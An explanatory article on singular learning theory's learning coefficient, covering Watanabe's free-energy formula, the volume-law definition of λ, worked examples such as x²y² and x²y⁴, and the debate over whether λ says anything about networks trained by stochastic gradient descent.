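# The learning coefficient as a geometric quantity, with and without Bayesian inference

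## Singular models and the Bayesian theory that produced the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, written λ, is a number defined for a statistical model and the data it has to fit. Roughly, it measures how much of the model's parameter vector has to be set carefully for a good fit. A low value means that the parameters can move a long way, in many directions, without making the fit much worse. The number comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s because the textbook theory of large samples breaks down for neural networks. Since 2023, other researchers have estimated λ for networks trained without Bayesian methods, and they and their critics disagree about what it means for those networks.

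### Losses, and the distance to the truth

A model here is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each choice w of d real parameters. For a neural network, w is the list of all its weights. The data are n independent samples from an unknown true distribution q(x).

The empirical loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(x_i|w) over the n samples, so it is high when w gives the observed samples low probability. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(x|w) when x is drawn from q. Familiar training losses have this form. For example, if the model is a network's output plus Gaussian noise, the loss is mean squared error, up to a scale and a constant.

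The Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w) measures how far the model at w is from the truth:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

K(w) is never negative, and it is zero only where p(x|w) and q(x) agree. It differs from the population loss L(w) by the entropy of q, which doesn't depend on w. L and K therefore have the same shape and can be used interchangeably in the theory. If K(w) = 0 for some w, the truth is "realizable" by the model.

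### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Classical statistics relies on both conditions, and a model that fails either one is singular.

Even a very small network can be singular. Take one input, one hidden unit and one output, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a, and suppose that the true function is zero. The network matches it whenever a = 0 or b = 0, whatever the other weight is, so the optimal parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. Near the crossing, K behaves like a²b². On the line a = 0, changing b does not change the function, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue there. Large networks contain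 many such degeneracies. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the general case, in which a zero column in one weight matrix lets the matching row of the matrix before it change freely.

Counting only the directions in which the loss curves is sometimes enough to repair the classical theory. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave Filan an example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If a model has ten parameters but its loss near the minimum is a sum of only eight squares, two directions are free and λ is 8/2. But at the crossing point of the small network, the matrix of second derivatives of a²b² is zero, so this method would give an effective dimension of zero even though the loss isn't flat. The learning coefficient there is 1/2, half that of a regular model with two parameters.

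*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) applies the word "regular" to the truth relative to the model, meaning that there is one optimal parameter, with positive definite curvature there. This usage is closer to what matters, because whether the classical theory applies depends on the true function. If the true function were tanh(x) instead of zero, the same small network would have ordinary bowl-shaped minima at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the classical theory would apply apart from this harmless duplication.

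None of the definitions so far needs a prior. Pepin Lehalleur (2024) gives the same definitions in the lecture slides *Singular learning theory* and remarks that the story up to this point is not particularly Bayesian. Defenders of a geometric reading of λ want to stop the theory at about this point.

### Prior, posterior and free energy

A Bayesian adds a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters that holds before any data arrive. The posterior reweights it by how well each parameter fits:

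p(w | data) = φ(w) e^(−nL_n(w)) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ φ(w) e^(−nL_n(w)) dw

The normalizing integral Z_n is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, so it is low when the model and prior together predicted the data well. Taking the negative log of the same integral over one region of parameter space gives that region's free energy, and regions with lower free energy hold more of the posterior probability.

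For a regular model, a short argument gives the size of F_n. Around its single minimum w*, the loss is a quadratic bowl. With n samples the factor e^(−nL_n(w)) is negligible unless w lies within about 1/√n of the bottom, in each of d directions. The prior mass of so small a ball is about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that is (d/2) log n. Hence

F_n = nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + O(1)

Every parameter costs half a log n. Dropping the bounded part leaves the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models.

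The full calculation integrates a Gaussian whose shape depends on the inverse of the Fisher matrix. As the introductory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* notes, a degenerate matrix has no inverse, so the derivation fails. In the one-unit network, the parameters that remain plausible given the data form a thin cross around the two axes, and no single Gaussian has that shape.

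### Watanabe's formula

Watanabe's theorem covers both cases:

F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

Here w* is any optimal parameter. The first term is the sample loss of w* multiplied by the sample size n. It grows in proportion to n and does not depend on degeneracy.

The second term is the complexity penalty, with λ replacing the earlier d/2. Geometrically, λ is the exponent by which the volume of the near-optimal set shrinks as the permitted excess loss goes to zero. In the third term, the multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d. This term slightly reduces the penalty when several directions tie for the slowest shrinkage, as a and b do at the crossing point above, where m = 2. In a regular model, m = 1 and the term disappears. The last term is random and stays bounded in probability as n grows. It includes the effects of the prior density and the curvature constants.

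With a million samples, log n is about 13.8 and log log n is about 2.6. The penalty is then about 13.8 for a regular model with two parameters and about 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 for the one-unit network with its zero target. These figures leave out the bounded term, which at any particular n could be as large as the gap between them. The theorem describes growth with n, and Murfet told Filan that the unknown lower-order terms are a good reason to check its consequences in experiments, even in toy systems.

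In a regular model λ = d/2, while in a singular one λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller. The bound holds because a smooth loss can't rise faster than quadratically as w leaves a minimum, so the near-optimal set always contains a ball as large, up to a constant, as the one in the regular case. This argument assumes that the prior is positive at the minimum. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that is proportional to the square root of the Fisher matrix's determinant, vanishes at the singularities, and under it λ is at least d/2 in a singular model. So λ as the Bayesian theory defines it depends on the prior as well as the loss. If the prior is positive at the optimal parameters, however, it doesn't affect λ, which then equals an invariant that algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT).

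The theorem also requires the parameter space to be compact and the log-likelihood ratio to be analytic in w. As it stands, it therefore excludes networks built from the rectified linear unit, an activation function with a kink at zero. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls an extension beyond analytic losses likely but doesn't prove it. A further condition, relatively finite variance, requires all optimal parameters to give the same distribution and the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio to be at most a constant times its average. This condition holds automatically when the true distribution is realizable. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) say in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

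### Where λ came from, and how it became local

Watanabe proved the core result about λ in 1999, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*. He showed that the average free energy, measured relative to the true distribution, follows the law λ log n − (m−1) log log n, and that λ ≤ d/2. People usually trace λ to his later work, Watanabe (2001), *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, and the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, which sets out the full theory.

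His worked example there adds a second hidden unit to the kind of network described above, giving f(x) = a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), again with zero as the true function (here d is a weight, and the model has four parameters). Near the origin the loss behaves like (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)². This polynomial is hard to integrate directly because its zero set crosses itself. Resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, guarantees a change of coordinates that turns such a function into a product of powers. Here the loss becomes s²t⁶u² times a positive factor, and the change of coordinates stretches volume by |s t³ u|, again up to a positive factor. Adding 1 to each variable's power in the stretching factor and dividing by its power in the loss gives 2/2, 4/6 and 2/2. The smallest is λ = 2/3.

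A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2. Adding a second hidden unit doubles the number of parameters but raises λ only from 1/2 to 2/3, because the target is still the zero function and the second unit is almost entirely redundant.

This calculation uses the geometry of the population loss. The empirical loss fluctuates around the population loss from sample to sample, and Watanabe devotes much of his proof to showing that these fluctuations affect only the bounded term of the formula.

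Watanabe's λ was also global, a single number for the whole parameter space, equal to the smallest value at any optimal parameter. This is awkward for studying a single trained network, which sits at one point and may not be at a global minimum. Lau and colleagues therefore made the definition local, in work that first appeared in 2023. They take a local minimum w* of the population loss and a small closed ball around it in which no parameter has lower loss, and treat the ball as its own parameter space, with the prior restricted to it. They assume relatively finite variance within the ball, and that no equally good parameter nearby is more degenerate than w*. The free energy of the ball then follows Watanabe's formula, with a local learning coefficient λ(w*) and a local multiplicity.

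In practice, people now estimate the local version of the learning coefficient (LLC). *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) does this for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and compares the estimates with the correct values known from theory.

### One path and one parameter vector

People rarely train large networks by computing a posterior, which is a distribution over all parameter vectors. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from a random parameter vector, then repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and takes a small step downhill. SGD produces a single parameter vector, whereas a Bayesian predicts by averaging over the posterior.

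Gradient descent and the posterior can behave very differently on the loss a²b². If gradient descent takes very small steps without noise, a² − b² stays constant along the path, so a run that starts at a = 2, b = 1 converges to a = √3, b = 0, regardless of the number of samples n. The posterior for the same loss spreads along both axes, and as n grows, its mass concentrates very slowly towards the point where they cross.

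Murfet explained to Filan that "learning" in Bayesian statistics refers to how the posterior changes as more data come in, while in deep learning it refers to the steps of training. He describes carrying a prediction from one to the other as a guess to be tested by experiment, with no rigorous justification so far.

SGD and Bayesian learning are related. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to the gradient steps, and a long enough run with small enough steps visits parameters approximately in proportion to the posterior. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) observes that SGLD has the same form as SGD except for the source of the noise, which is independent and identically distributed in SGLD. In SGD the noise comes from the choice of batch, so its size and direction vary with w. Levine calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning but not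 directly so for SGD, and adds that Khan and Rue have derived SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Their derivation is suggestive, but it doesn't by itself determine where a finite run of SGD ends up.

Time is another obstacle. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order in which noise goes to zero and training time goes to infinity can matter. If the noise goes to zero first, the network can stay stuck in a local minimum forever. If training time goes to infinity first, at each noise level, the network can't stay stuck, because any noise will eventually carry it out. Noiseless gradient descent corresponds to the first order of limits and the posterior to the second.

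Current work applies the Bayesian theory to networks trained by SGD by constructing a posterior around a network that SGD has already found. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual procedure: take a point on the training path, centre a Gaussian prior on it, and sample from the resulting posterior to learn about the local geometry. This leaves open what λ means for a network that did not come from a posterior.

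## The defenders' case: a volume exponent defined without a posterior

A network trained by SGD still has a population loss L and a location w\* in parameter space. Defenders of a geometric reading argue that L and w\* are enough to define λ, so λ exists however the network was trained. Furman and Lau make the claim most directly. They call the learning coefficient "a natural invariant of the local geometry of the population loss" and add that it has an information-theoretic reading that "makes sense without any of the machinery of Bayesian statistics". The argument for this is almost entirely mathematical.

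### The volume law

Take a local minimum w\* of L and the small ball B around it from the local definition. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the near-optimal set:

V(ε) = Vol{ w in B : L(w) − L(w\*) < ε }

Suppose that L is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series, and that it isn't constant. Then, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

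Here c is a positive constant, the exponent λ is a positive rational number called the local learning coefficient, and m is a positive whole number called the local multiplicity. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1.

The volume law involves no model, data or prior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) states it for any nonnegative real-analytic function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) writes λ as the limit of ε · d/dε log V(ε) as ε → 0. This is the limiting slope of log V(ε) against log ε, which the logarithmic factor does not affect.

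Some versions of the definition, such as the one in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), weight the volume by a prior φ(w). A continuous prior that is positive at w\* can change c but not λ or m.

### Three landscapes with two parameters

For the loss x² + y², the near-optimal set is a disc of radius √ε with area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. This is the regular case, in which λ is half the number of parameters.

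The loss x²y⁴ is zero on both axes. On the unit square, where x and y run from 0 to 1, x²y⁴ < ε means that xy² < √ε. If y is below ε^(1/4), every x qualifies, which gives a strip of area ε^(1/4). For larger y, x has to stay below √ε/y². Integrating this bound from y = ε^(1/4) to y = 1 adds ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2). The total is

V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2)

The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The other three quadrants around the origin each contribute the same area, which multiplies c by four but doesn't change the exponent.

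The loss x²y² is the crossing from the one-unit network with a zero target. Write δ for √ε, so that the condition becomes xy < δ. The strip with x below δ has area δ, and integrating δ/x from x = δ to x = 1 gives the rest:

V(ε) = δ + δ log(1/δ) = √ε + ½ √ε log(1/ε)

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because every order of magnitude of x contributes the same area, and the number of orders of magnitude that contribute grows as δ shrinks. For example, the part of the set with x between 0.01 and 0.1 and the part with x between 0.001 and 0.01 each have area δ log 10.

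The next table gives the near-optimal share of the square in which x and y both run from −1 to 1.

| Tolerance ε | x² + y² | x²y² | x²y⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00008 | 0.056 | 0.19 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000000008 | 0.0010 | 0.020 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0000000000008 | 0.000015 | 0.0020 |

Each row has a tolerance 10,000 times smaller than the row above. The disc shrinks by the same factor, and the x²y⁴ set by a factor of about 10. The factor for x²y² should settle at 100, but the logarithm delays this, so the factor is about 55 for the first step and 69 for the second. A straight line through the last two rows on a log–log plot would give an exponent of 0.46 for x²y², but the true value is 0.5.

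The exponent also varies from point to point within one landscape. Near a point on the line x = 0 other than the origin, x²y⁴ behaves like a multiple of x², and the local exponent is 1/2. Near any point on the line y = 0, it is 1/4. The ball therefore has to be small. A ball of radius 1/2 around the point (0, 1) gives 1/2, but a ball of radius 2 around the same point reaches the line y = 0 and gives 1/4, because the volume near that line shrinks most slowly and eventually makes up almost all of the total.

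Larsson compares points by ordering their pairs (λ, m) by how slowly the volume decays. The smaller λ comes first, and when λ is equal, the larger m comes first. In the landscape x²y², the crossing therefore comes before the other points on the two lines, although λ is 1/2 at all of them.

### Why there is always an exponent

The exponent is easy to find if the loss is a monomial, a single product of powers. Suppose the excess loss is u^(2k) in one variable u, and the volume is weighted by |u|^h. The loss is below ε when |u| < ε^(1/(2k)), and the weighted volume of that interval is a constant times ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several variables, each has its own exponent (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest of these is the exponent of the volume, and each additional variable that ties for smallest contributes a factor of log(1/ε).

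Most losses aren't monomials, but Hironaka's resolution of singularities supplies coordinates u in which they locally are. The map w = g(u) from the new coordinates to the old ones can squash a whole curve or surface onto a single point of the solution set, but elsewhere it is an ordinary change of variables. Near the solution set it can be arranged in coordinate patches, and in each patch the excess loss becomes

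u_1^(2k_1) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

The Jacobian determinant, the factor by which g stretches volume, becomes u_1^(h_1) · … · u_d^(h_d), up to sign and a positive factor. The monomial calculation then applies in every patch, which gives the rule behind Watanabe's two-unit example:

λ = the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all patches and all j with k_j > 0

The multiplicity m is the largest number of variables that attain this minimum in any one patch. Since the k_j and h_j are whole numbers, λ is rational. Different resolutions produce different k_j and h_j, but they all give the same λ, because V(ε) does not depend on the resolution.

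For x² + y², the substitution x = u, y = uv is enough. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and the Jacobian determinant is u. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so λ depends only on the exponents of u. This gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the exponent obtained from the area of the disc. A second patch, with x and y exchanged, covers the remaining directions and gives the same value.

The same substitution turns the loss x²y²(x + y)², which is zero on three lines through the origin, into u⁶v²(1 + v)². Here u contributes (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3, and the two zeros in v contribute 1/2 each. So λ = 1/3, the value Pepin Lehalleur lists for this function. Away from the origin, each line has exponent 1/2. Adding a third line through the crossing point lowers the exponent, whereas two crossing lines left it at 1/2 and only added a logarithmic factor to the volume.

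Watanabe's theory usually defines λ by a zeta function. Write K(w) for the excess loss L(w) − L(w\*), and define

ζ(z) = ∫_B K(w)^z φ(w) dw

This integral converges when z has positive real part, and analytic continuation extends it to the rest of the plane except for isolated poles, where it becomes infinite. The poles lie on the negative real axis, and the one closest to zero is at −λ and has order m. The poles arise as in the monomial case, where the integral of u^(2kz+h) from 0 to 1 is 1/(2kz + h + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −(h + 1)/(2k).

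Algebraic geometers define the number as the real log canonical threshold, the value of s at which the integral of K(w)^(−s) near the minimum stops being finite. For K = x², the integral of x^(−2s) near zero is finite only if s < 1/2, so the threshold is 1/2. More near-optimal volume lowers the threshold because the integral diverges at a smaller s.

Pepin Lehalleur credits the equivalence of the volume, zeta-function and integral descriptions to Arnold, Gusein-Zade and Varchenko, who studied singularities of functions. He also points to a parallel invariant of complex functions, the log canonical threshold, a standard object in algebraic geometry. This history supports the defenders' case because λ would have a definition, a name and a body of theorems even if nobody had applied it to statistics.

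### From the volume law to the Bayesian formula

The Bayesian theory gets λ from an integral of e^(−nL_n(w)). To see where it comes from, replace the random empirical loss with the population loss, subtract its minimum and drop the prior. This leaves

Z(β) = ∫_B e^(−βK(w)) dw

where β is simply a large positive number. All parameters with excess loss t contribute the same factor e^(−βt), so the integral can run over values of t instead of over parameters. The volume of parameters with excess loss between t and t + dt is dV(t). Hence, after an integration by parts,

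Z(β) = ∫_0^∞ e^(−βt) dV(t) = β ∫_0^∞ e^(−βt) V(t) dt

The last integral is the Laplace transform of V. For large β, the factor e^(−βt) suppresses everything beyond a few multiples of t = 1/β, so only the behaviour of V at small t matters. Inserting the volume law and substituting s = βt gives

Z(β) ≈ c β^(−λ) ∫_0^∞ e^(−s) s^λ (log β − log s)^(m−1) ds ≈ c Γ(λ + 1) β^(−λ) (log β)^(m−1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which contributes only a constant factor. For x² + y², where c = π and λ = 1, the formula gives π/β, the Gaussian integral over the plane.

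Taking minus the logarithm turns this into

−log Z(β) = λ log β − (m−1) log log β + a constant + terms that vanish

With β = n, the first two terms are λ log n and −(m−1) log log n, as in Watanabe's formula. The argument also works in reverse. Larsson connects the integral and the volume using Karamata's Tauberian theorem, a classical result that recovers the behaviour of V at small ε from that of its Laplace transform at large β.

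λ appears in the Bayesian formula because the posterior adds up parameters by volume, and the volume already scales with exponent λ. A sample of n examples sets the tolerance ε at about 1/n. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes the LLC as an invariant of the population loss that controls how the posterior concentrates when the dataset is large, even though the posterior itself depends on the empirical loss and the prior.

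The volume law also needs weaker assumptions than the Bayesian free energy formula. Lau and colleagues' derivation of that formula assumes relatively finite variance, and they don't rule out that this assumption fails for real data. An analytic population loss has a volume exponent at each of its minima even if the assumption fails.

Furman and Lau mention a physical interpretation of the same integral, in which K is the energy of a system and 1/β is its temperature. The average energy is minus the derivative of log Z(β) with respect to β, which is close to λ/β at low temperature. The energy therefore rises by λ per unit of temperature, which makes λ the heat capacity. For a quadratic bowl, this is the textbook rule that each direction contributes 1/2. Methods for estimating λ by SGLD rely on this relation, though λ itself does not depend on sampling.

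### Bits needed to halve the error

A near-optimal set that fills a fraction V(ε)/Vol(B) of the ball takes

−log₂ [V(ε)/Vol(B)]

bits to specify. If the set fills a quarter of the ball, for example, two yes-or-no answers are enough. Lau and colleagues trace this way of measuring complexity to the literature on minimum description length, which judges a model by how briefly one can write it down, and to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who used it in 1997 to measure the complexity of trained networks.

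The number of bits depends on the choice of ε, but the number added each time ε is halved approaches a constant as ε shrinks. If m = 1, halving a small ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so halving an already small excess loss takes about λ more bits.

In a regular model with d parameters, halving the loss tolerance ε takes d/2 more bits. The loss is quadratic there, so each parameter must be located √2 times more precisely, which takes half a bit. At the origin of x²y⁴, each halving takes only a quarter of a bit. For x²y², the logarithmic factor again slows convergence to the limit. Halving ε from 10⁻⁴ takes about 0.41 bits, and the number rises slowly towards 0.5 as ε shrinks.

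In this sense, a low λ means that refining a solution takes few extra bits. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as "slack" or redundancy in the solution, since moving in many directions in parameter space has little effect on the loss. This reading uses only the loss function and a uniform measure of volume. A code that assigned shorter descriptions to some parameters would give different total lengths.

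### A rate of shrinkage, not a size

A region can have a low λ and still be small. Suppose the near-optimal volume is 100ε in one region and 0.01ε^(1/2) in another. The second region has the lower exponent, 1/2 against 1. But at ε = 10⁻⁴ the volumes are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the first region is a hundred times larger. The volumes are equal at ε = 10⁻⁸, and the second region is larger only when ε is smaller than that.

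Murfet has stressed this distinction in reply to readers who interpret λ as the size of a basin. He describes λ as a microscopic quantity that measures how hard it is to improve a parameter that is already nearly optimal, and says that a large basin is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low λ.

The Bayesian formula shows the same crossover. If both regions have the same minimum loss, the second has a free energy penalty of log 10,000, or about 9.2. Its lower λ reduces its free energy by ½ log n relative to the first, so the two are equal at about n = 10⁸. The exponent always dominates asymptotically, but at a given tolerance or sample size the constant c also matters, and c is much harder to obtain. Pepin Lehalleur notes that an isolated minimum with positive definite curvature is one of very few cases with a simple formula for c.

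### Why curvature is not enough

Researchers usually measure the flatness of a minimum with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If all eigenvalues of H are positive, the near-optimal set is approximately an ellipsoid, and

V(ε) ≈ v_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √(det H)

where v_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. The exponent is d/2 at every minimum of this kind. Only the determinant distinguishes one from another, so log det H is a sensible measure of flatness.

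A zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero, so the formula gives an infinite volume. A common repair is to add a small constant η to the eigenvalues. At the origin of x²y⁴, where H is the zero matrix, this gives a predicted area of 2πε/η. The prediction is finite, but it depends on an arbitrary η, and for any fixed η it shrinks in proportion to ε, whereas the true area shrinks as ε^(1/4).

Lau and colleagues make this criticism of two 2018 papers, by Zhang and colleagues and by Smith and Le, that tried to explain a preference for flat minima using free energy. Both used ½ log det H, which Lau and colleagues call ill-defined for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues had themselves written that minima with singular Hessians needed a more refined measure. Smith and Le argued that degeneracy was not a major limitation, but Lau and colleagues accept this only for a very benign type of degeneracy.

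The benign case is that of Murfet's ten-parameter example, in which the loss is a sum of squares and the remaining parameters are free. There λ is half the rank of the Hessian, as Bushnaq and colleagues explain. It is also half the codimension of the solution set, meaning the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of optimal parameters. In other cases the two counts can disagree with each other and with λ, as they do at the origin of several simple losses:

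| Loss | Half the Hessian rank | Half the codimension | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x², with y free | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x²y² | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x²y²(x + y)² | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The counts still bound λ. It is at least half the Hessian rank, because each direction of nonzero curvature contributes at least 1/2. It is at most half the codimension of the solution set at a point, by the same argument that gave λ ≤ d/2, with a tube around the solution set in place of a ball. Where λ falls between these bounds depends on higher-order terms and on how the pieces of the solution set meet. For example, the last four losses in the table all have zero Hessian at the origin, but λ takes three different values among them.

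Even where the Hessian has the right rank, the size of its eigenvalues can mislead. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) considers a toy model that depends only on the product xy, whose best value is 1, so the optimal parameters (b, 1/b) all compute the same thing. With the loss (xy − 1)², the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2(b² + 1/b²). This is 4 at b = 1 and about 18 at b = 3, so by this measure the minimum at b = 3 is more than four times as sharp. The paper calculates that the basin volume does not depend on b in this model. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at every one of these minima, and more generally no smooth, invertible change of coordinates can alter it.

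### How much the defenders claim

In a regular model, the Bayesian free energy contains the number of parameters in its log n term and the determinant of the Hessian in its bounded term, but both quantities also make sense outside Bayesian inference. The coefficient λ takes the place of half the parameter count in the same formula, and the volume law defines it without a posterior. On this point the defenders' argument is sound, given an analytic loss and a local minimum.

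If two minima have different learning coefficients, no smooth change of coordinates can turn the landscape around one into the landscape around the other. A difference in λ is therefore a real difference in local geometry, whether SGD or another algorithm found the minima. It does not show that the algorithm was more likely to find the minimum with the lower λ, or that the network at that minimum will make better predictions on new data.

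Lau et al. and Furman and Lau both expect λ to be useful as a geometric measure outside Bayesian learning, but they acknowledge that "whether the connection with generalization will continue to hold is unknown". They also both describe a network architecture as biased towards solutions with low λ. In a footnote to the word "biased", they write that this role of the coefficient is "only rigorously established for Bayesian learning", and that they suspect it applies to SGD as well.

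## The sceptics' case: volume matters only to a learner that samples by volume

Sceptics of the geometric reading mostly accept the volume law and Watanabe's theorems, but they doubt that the volume of the near-optimal set much affects where an optimizer ends up. A posterior weights every region of parameter space by its volume and its fit to the data, whereas SGD follows a single path.

That path covers almost none of the space. Halving the range of each of 100 parameters gives 2¹⁰⁰ cells, about 10³⁰, and a run of a million steps can enter at most a million of them. A sampler such as SGLD visits just as few, but a long enough run still reproduces the posterior's proportions, which SGD isn't guaranteed to do.

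The loss x²y² shows how much sampling by volume can differ from gradient descent. Suppose a learner picks a parameter uniformly from the near-optimal part of the square in which x and y run from −1 to 1. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, it has an 18% chance of landing near the origin, where the two lines of minima cross, with both coordinates smaller than 0.1 in size. The chance rises to 55% at 10⁻⁸ and 69% at 10⁻¹². Noiseless gradient descent, which keeps x² − y² constant, finishes that close to the origin only if x² and y² differ by less than 0.01 at the start. About 3.5% of the starting points in the square meet this condition, whatever the tolerance.

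Real SGD is noisy, and noise can break the conservation law. But the argument for low λ then depends on what the noise does, which the volume law does not describe.

### No known pull towards the most singular points

The online post *My impression of singular learning theory* and the comments under it make this objection. The post starts from a simpler theory, in which each weight has finitely many possible values and many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose training settles into a long-run distribution in which a setting with loss L has probability proportional to e^(−βL), for some constant β. The probability of ending with a particular function is then proportional to e^(−βL) times the number of settings that compute it. Functions computed by more settings therefore have an advantage, and the argument uses no algebraic geometry.

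One commenter replied that the basic idea that degeneracy creates a bias towards simple functions goes back to the 1990s. In the commenter's view, singular learning theory adds that volume clusters around singular points as the tolerance shrinks. The commenter could see why SGD would favour broad basins in general, but saw no mechanism that would attract it to "weird points where many broad basins intersect".

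The post's author was willing to grant that the worst singularities dominate the long-run behaviour of SGD, but could not derive any new prediction about neural networks from this. For a network that computes f(x) = abx with zero as its target, the loss is a²b², which is minimised on the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. Every parameter on these lines computes the same function, so the network's predictions are the same whether training ends where the lines cross or elsewhere on them.

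Another commenter answered that it could matter if training stops early. At the crossing, an error of 0.01 in both weights gives the function a slope of 0.0001. At a = 0, b = 1, the same error gives a slope of about 0.01. This is an advantage of degenerate solutions, but it gives no reason to expect SGD to find them. The commenter also wasn't sure that defenders had this advantage in mind.

The author's concession about long-run behaviour may also have been too generous, because it relies on treating SGD as a Langevin process with equally strong noise everywhere. The author admitted that this is hard to justify rigorously, but guessed that the variation in SGD's noise was negligible in practice. A commenter cited a paper that suggested otherwise, and expected uneven noise to push SGD away from noisier regions, changing the equilibrium.

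The author then tried to calculate a learning rate from the theory. With learning rate η and batches of b tokens, the long-run distribution is proportional to

exp(−2bL / (ησ²))

where L is the average loss per token and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise for one weight. The author took σ² to be about 1/N for a model with N parameters. A Bayesian update on D tokens would give exp(−DL) instead. The two agree if η is about 2Nb/D. For a billion parameters, a million tokens per batch and 20 billion training tokens, that is a learning rate of about 100,000, whereas the rates people use are far below 1. The author called the formula "a pretty bad prediction" and concluded that the picture probably left out something important.

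The author also argued in the thread that if good generalization depended on the fine structure of singularities, it should have suffered when people began to train networks with lower-precision numbers, and it did not. This counts against explanations that need the limit of zero tolerance. It is a weaker argument against a claim about volumes at tolerances that a network can resolve, because rounding leaves those volumes roughly unchanged.

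### What theorems about infinite data add

In 2023 Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalization in neural networks, was willing to treat SGD as roughly Bayesian but objected that the theory's main results concern the limit of infinite data, where generalization isn't mysterious.

His argument uses a standard theorem about binary classification. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a model is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. If this number is finite, a learner that minimizes training error will, given enough data, almost certainly have a true error close to the best the model can achieve. The theorem holds for any data distribution and involves neither a posterior nor the geometry of the loss. For Skalse, the puzzle is why a network with 500,000 parameters does well after training on only 50,000 images, when it could also have fitted random labels.

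Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the Bayesian theory does bear on generalization, since it shows that λ sets the rate at which a Bayesian learner's average error falls. λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions, whereas the VC dimension depends only on the class of functions and gives a worst-case guarantee.

The one-unit network a·tanh(bx) supports Foré. Its λ is 1/2 if the true function is zero and 1 if it is tanh(x), even though the class of functions is the same, so λ contains information that a VC bound leaves out. But Foré also accepted that practitioners usually train with SGD, measure a different kind of error and care about finite samples. The narrower part of Skalse's objection therefore still stands, since a theorem about very large n may be of little use at the sample sizes people have.

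How large n must be varies from case to case. For x²y², the share of near-optimal volume close to the crossing tends to 100%, but it reaches 90% only at a tolerance ε of about 10⁻³⁹, which corresponds to about 10³⁹ examples. The share approaches 100% faster where the crossing has a lower exponent than the lines that meet there. Even then, the change can be slow. For x²y²(x + y)², the share away from the crossing shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/6), so making ε a million times smaller reduces that share only about tenfold.

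The bounded term in the free energy formula can also matter at realistic sample sizes. Murfet told Filan that it was "not insignificant" in his group's experiments on a toy model of superposition, a small network that stores more features than it has dimensions. He thought the term could favour some regions over others across a substantial range of n, possibly including the range typical of experiments.

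Skalse also worried about losses that aren't analytic. His example, the smaller of |x| and |y|, has the same two lines of minima as x²y², but its near-optimal region is a strip of constant width along each line. About 10% of that region's area lies within 0.1 of the crossing at every small tolerance, so the crossing never dominates. Networks of rectified linear units have kinks too. Skalse didn't consider this serious by itself, since smooth functions can approximate the kinks, but he thought it might become serious in combination with the infinite-data limit. A smooth approximation to his loss is flatter near the crossing, and in the limit that extra flatness makes the crossing dominate.

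### How different sampling and SGD are

Skalse rejected the common complaint that the theory is Bayesian while training is not. He considered gradient descent close enough to Bayesian sampling in practice. Dmitry Vaintrob disagreed in a comment on the post. He was more sympathetic to the theory than Skalse was, but said the difference between SGD and sampling matters much more than many people realize.

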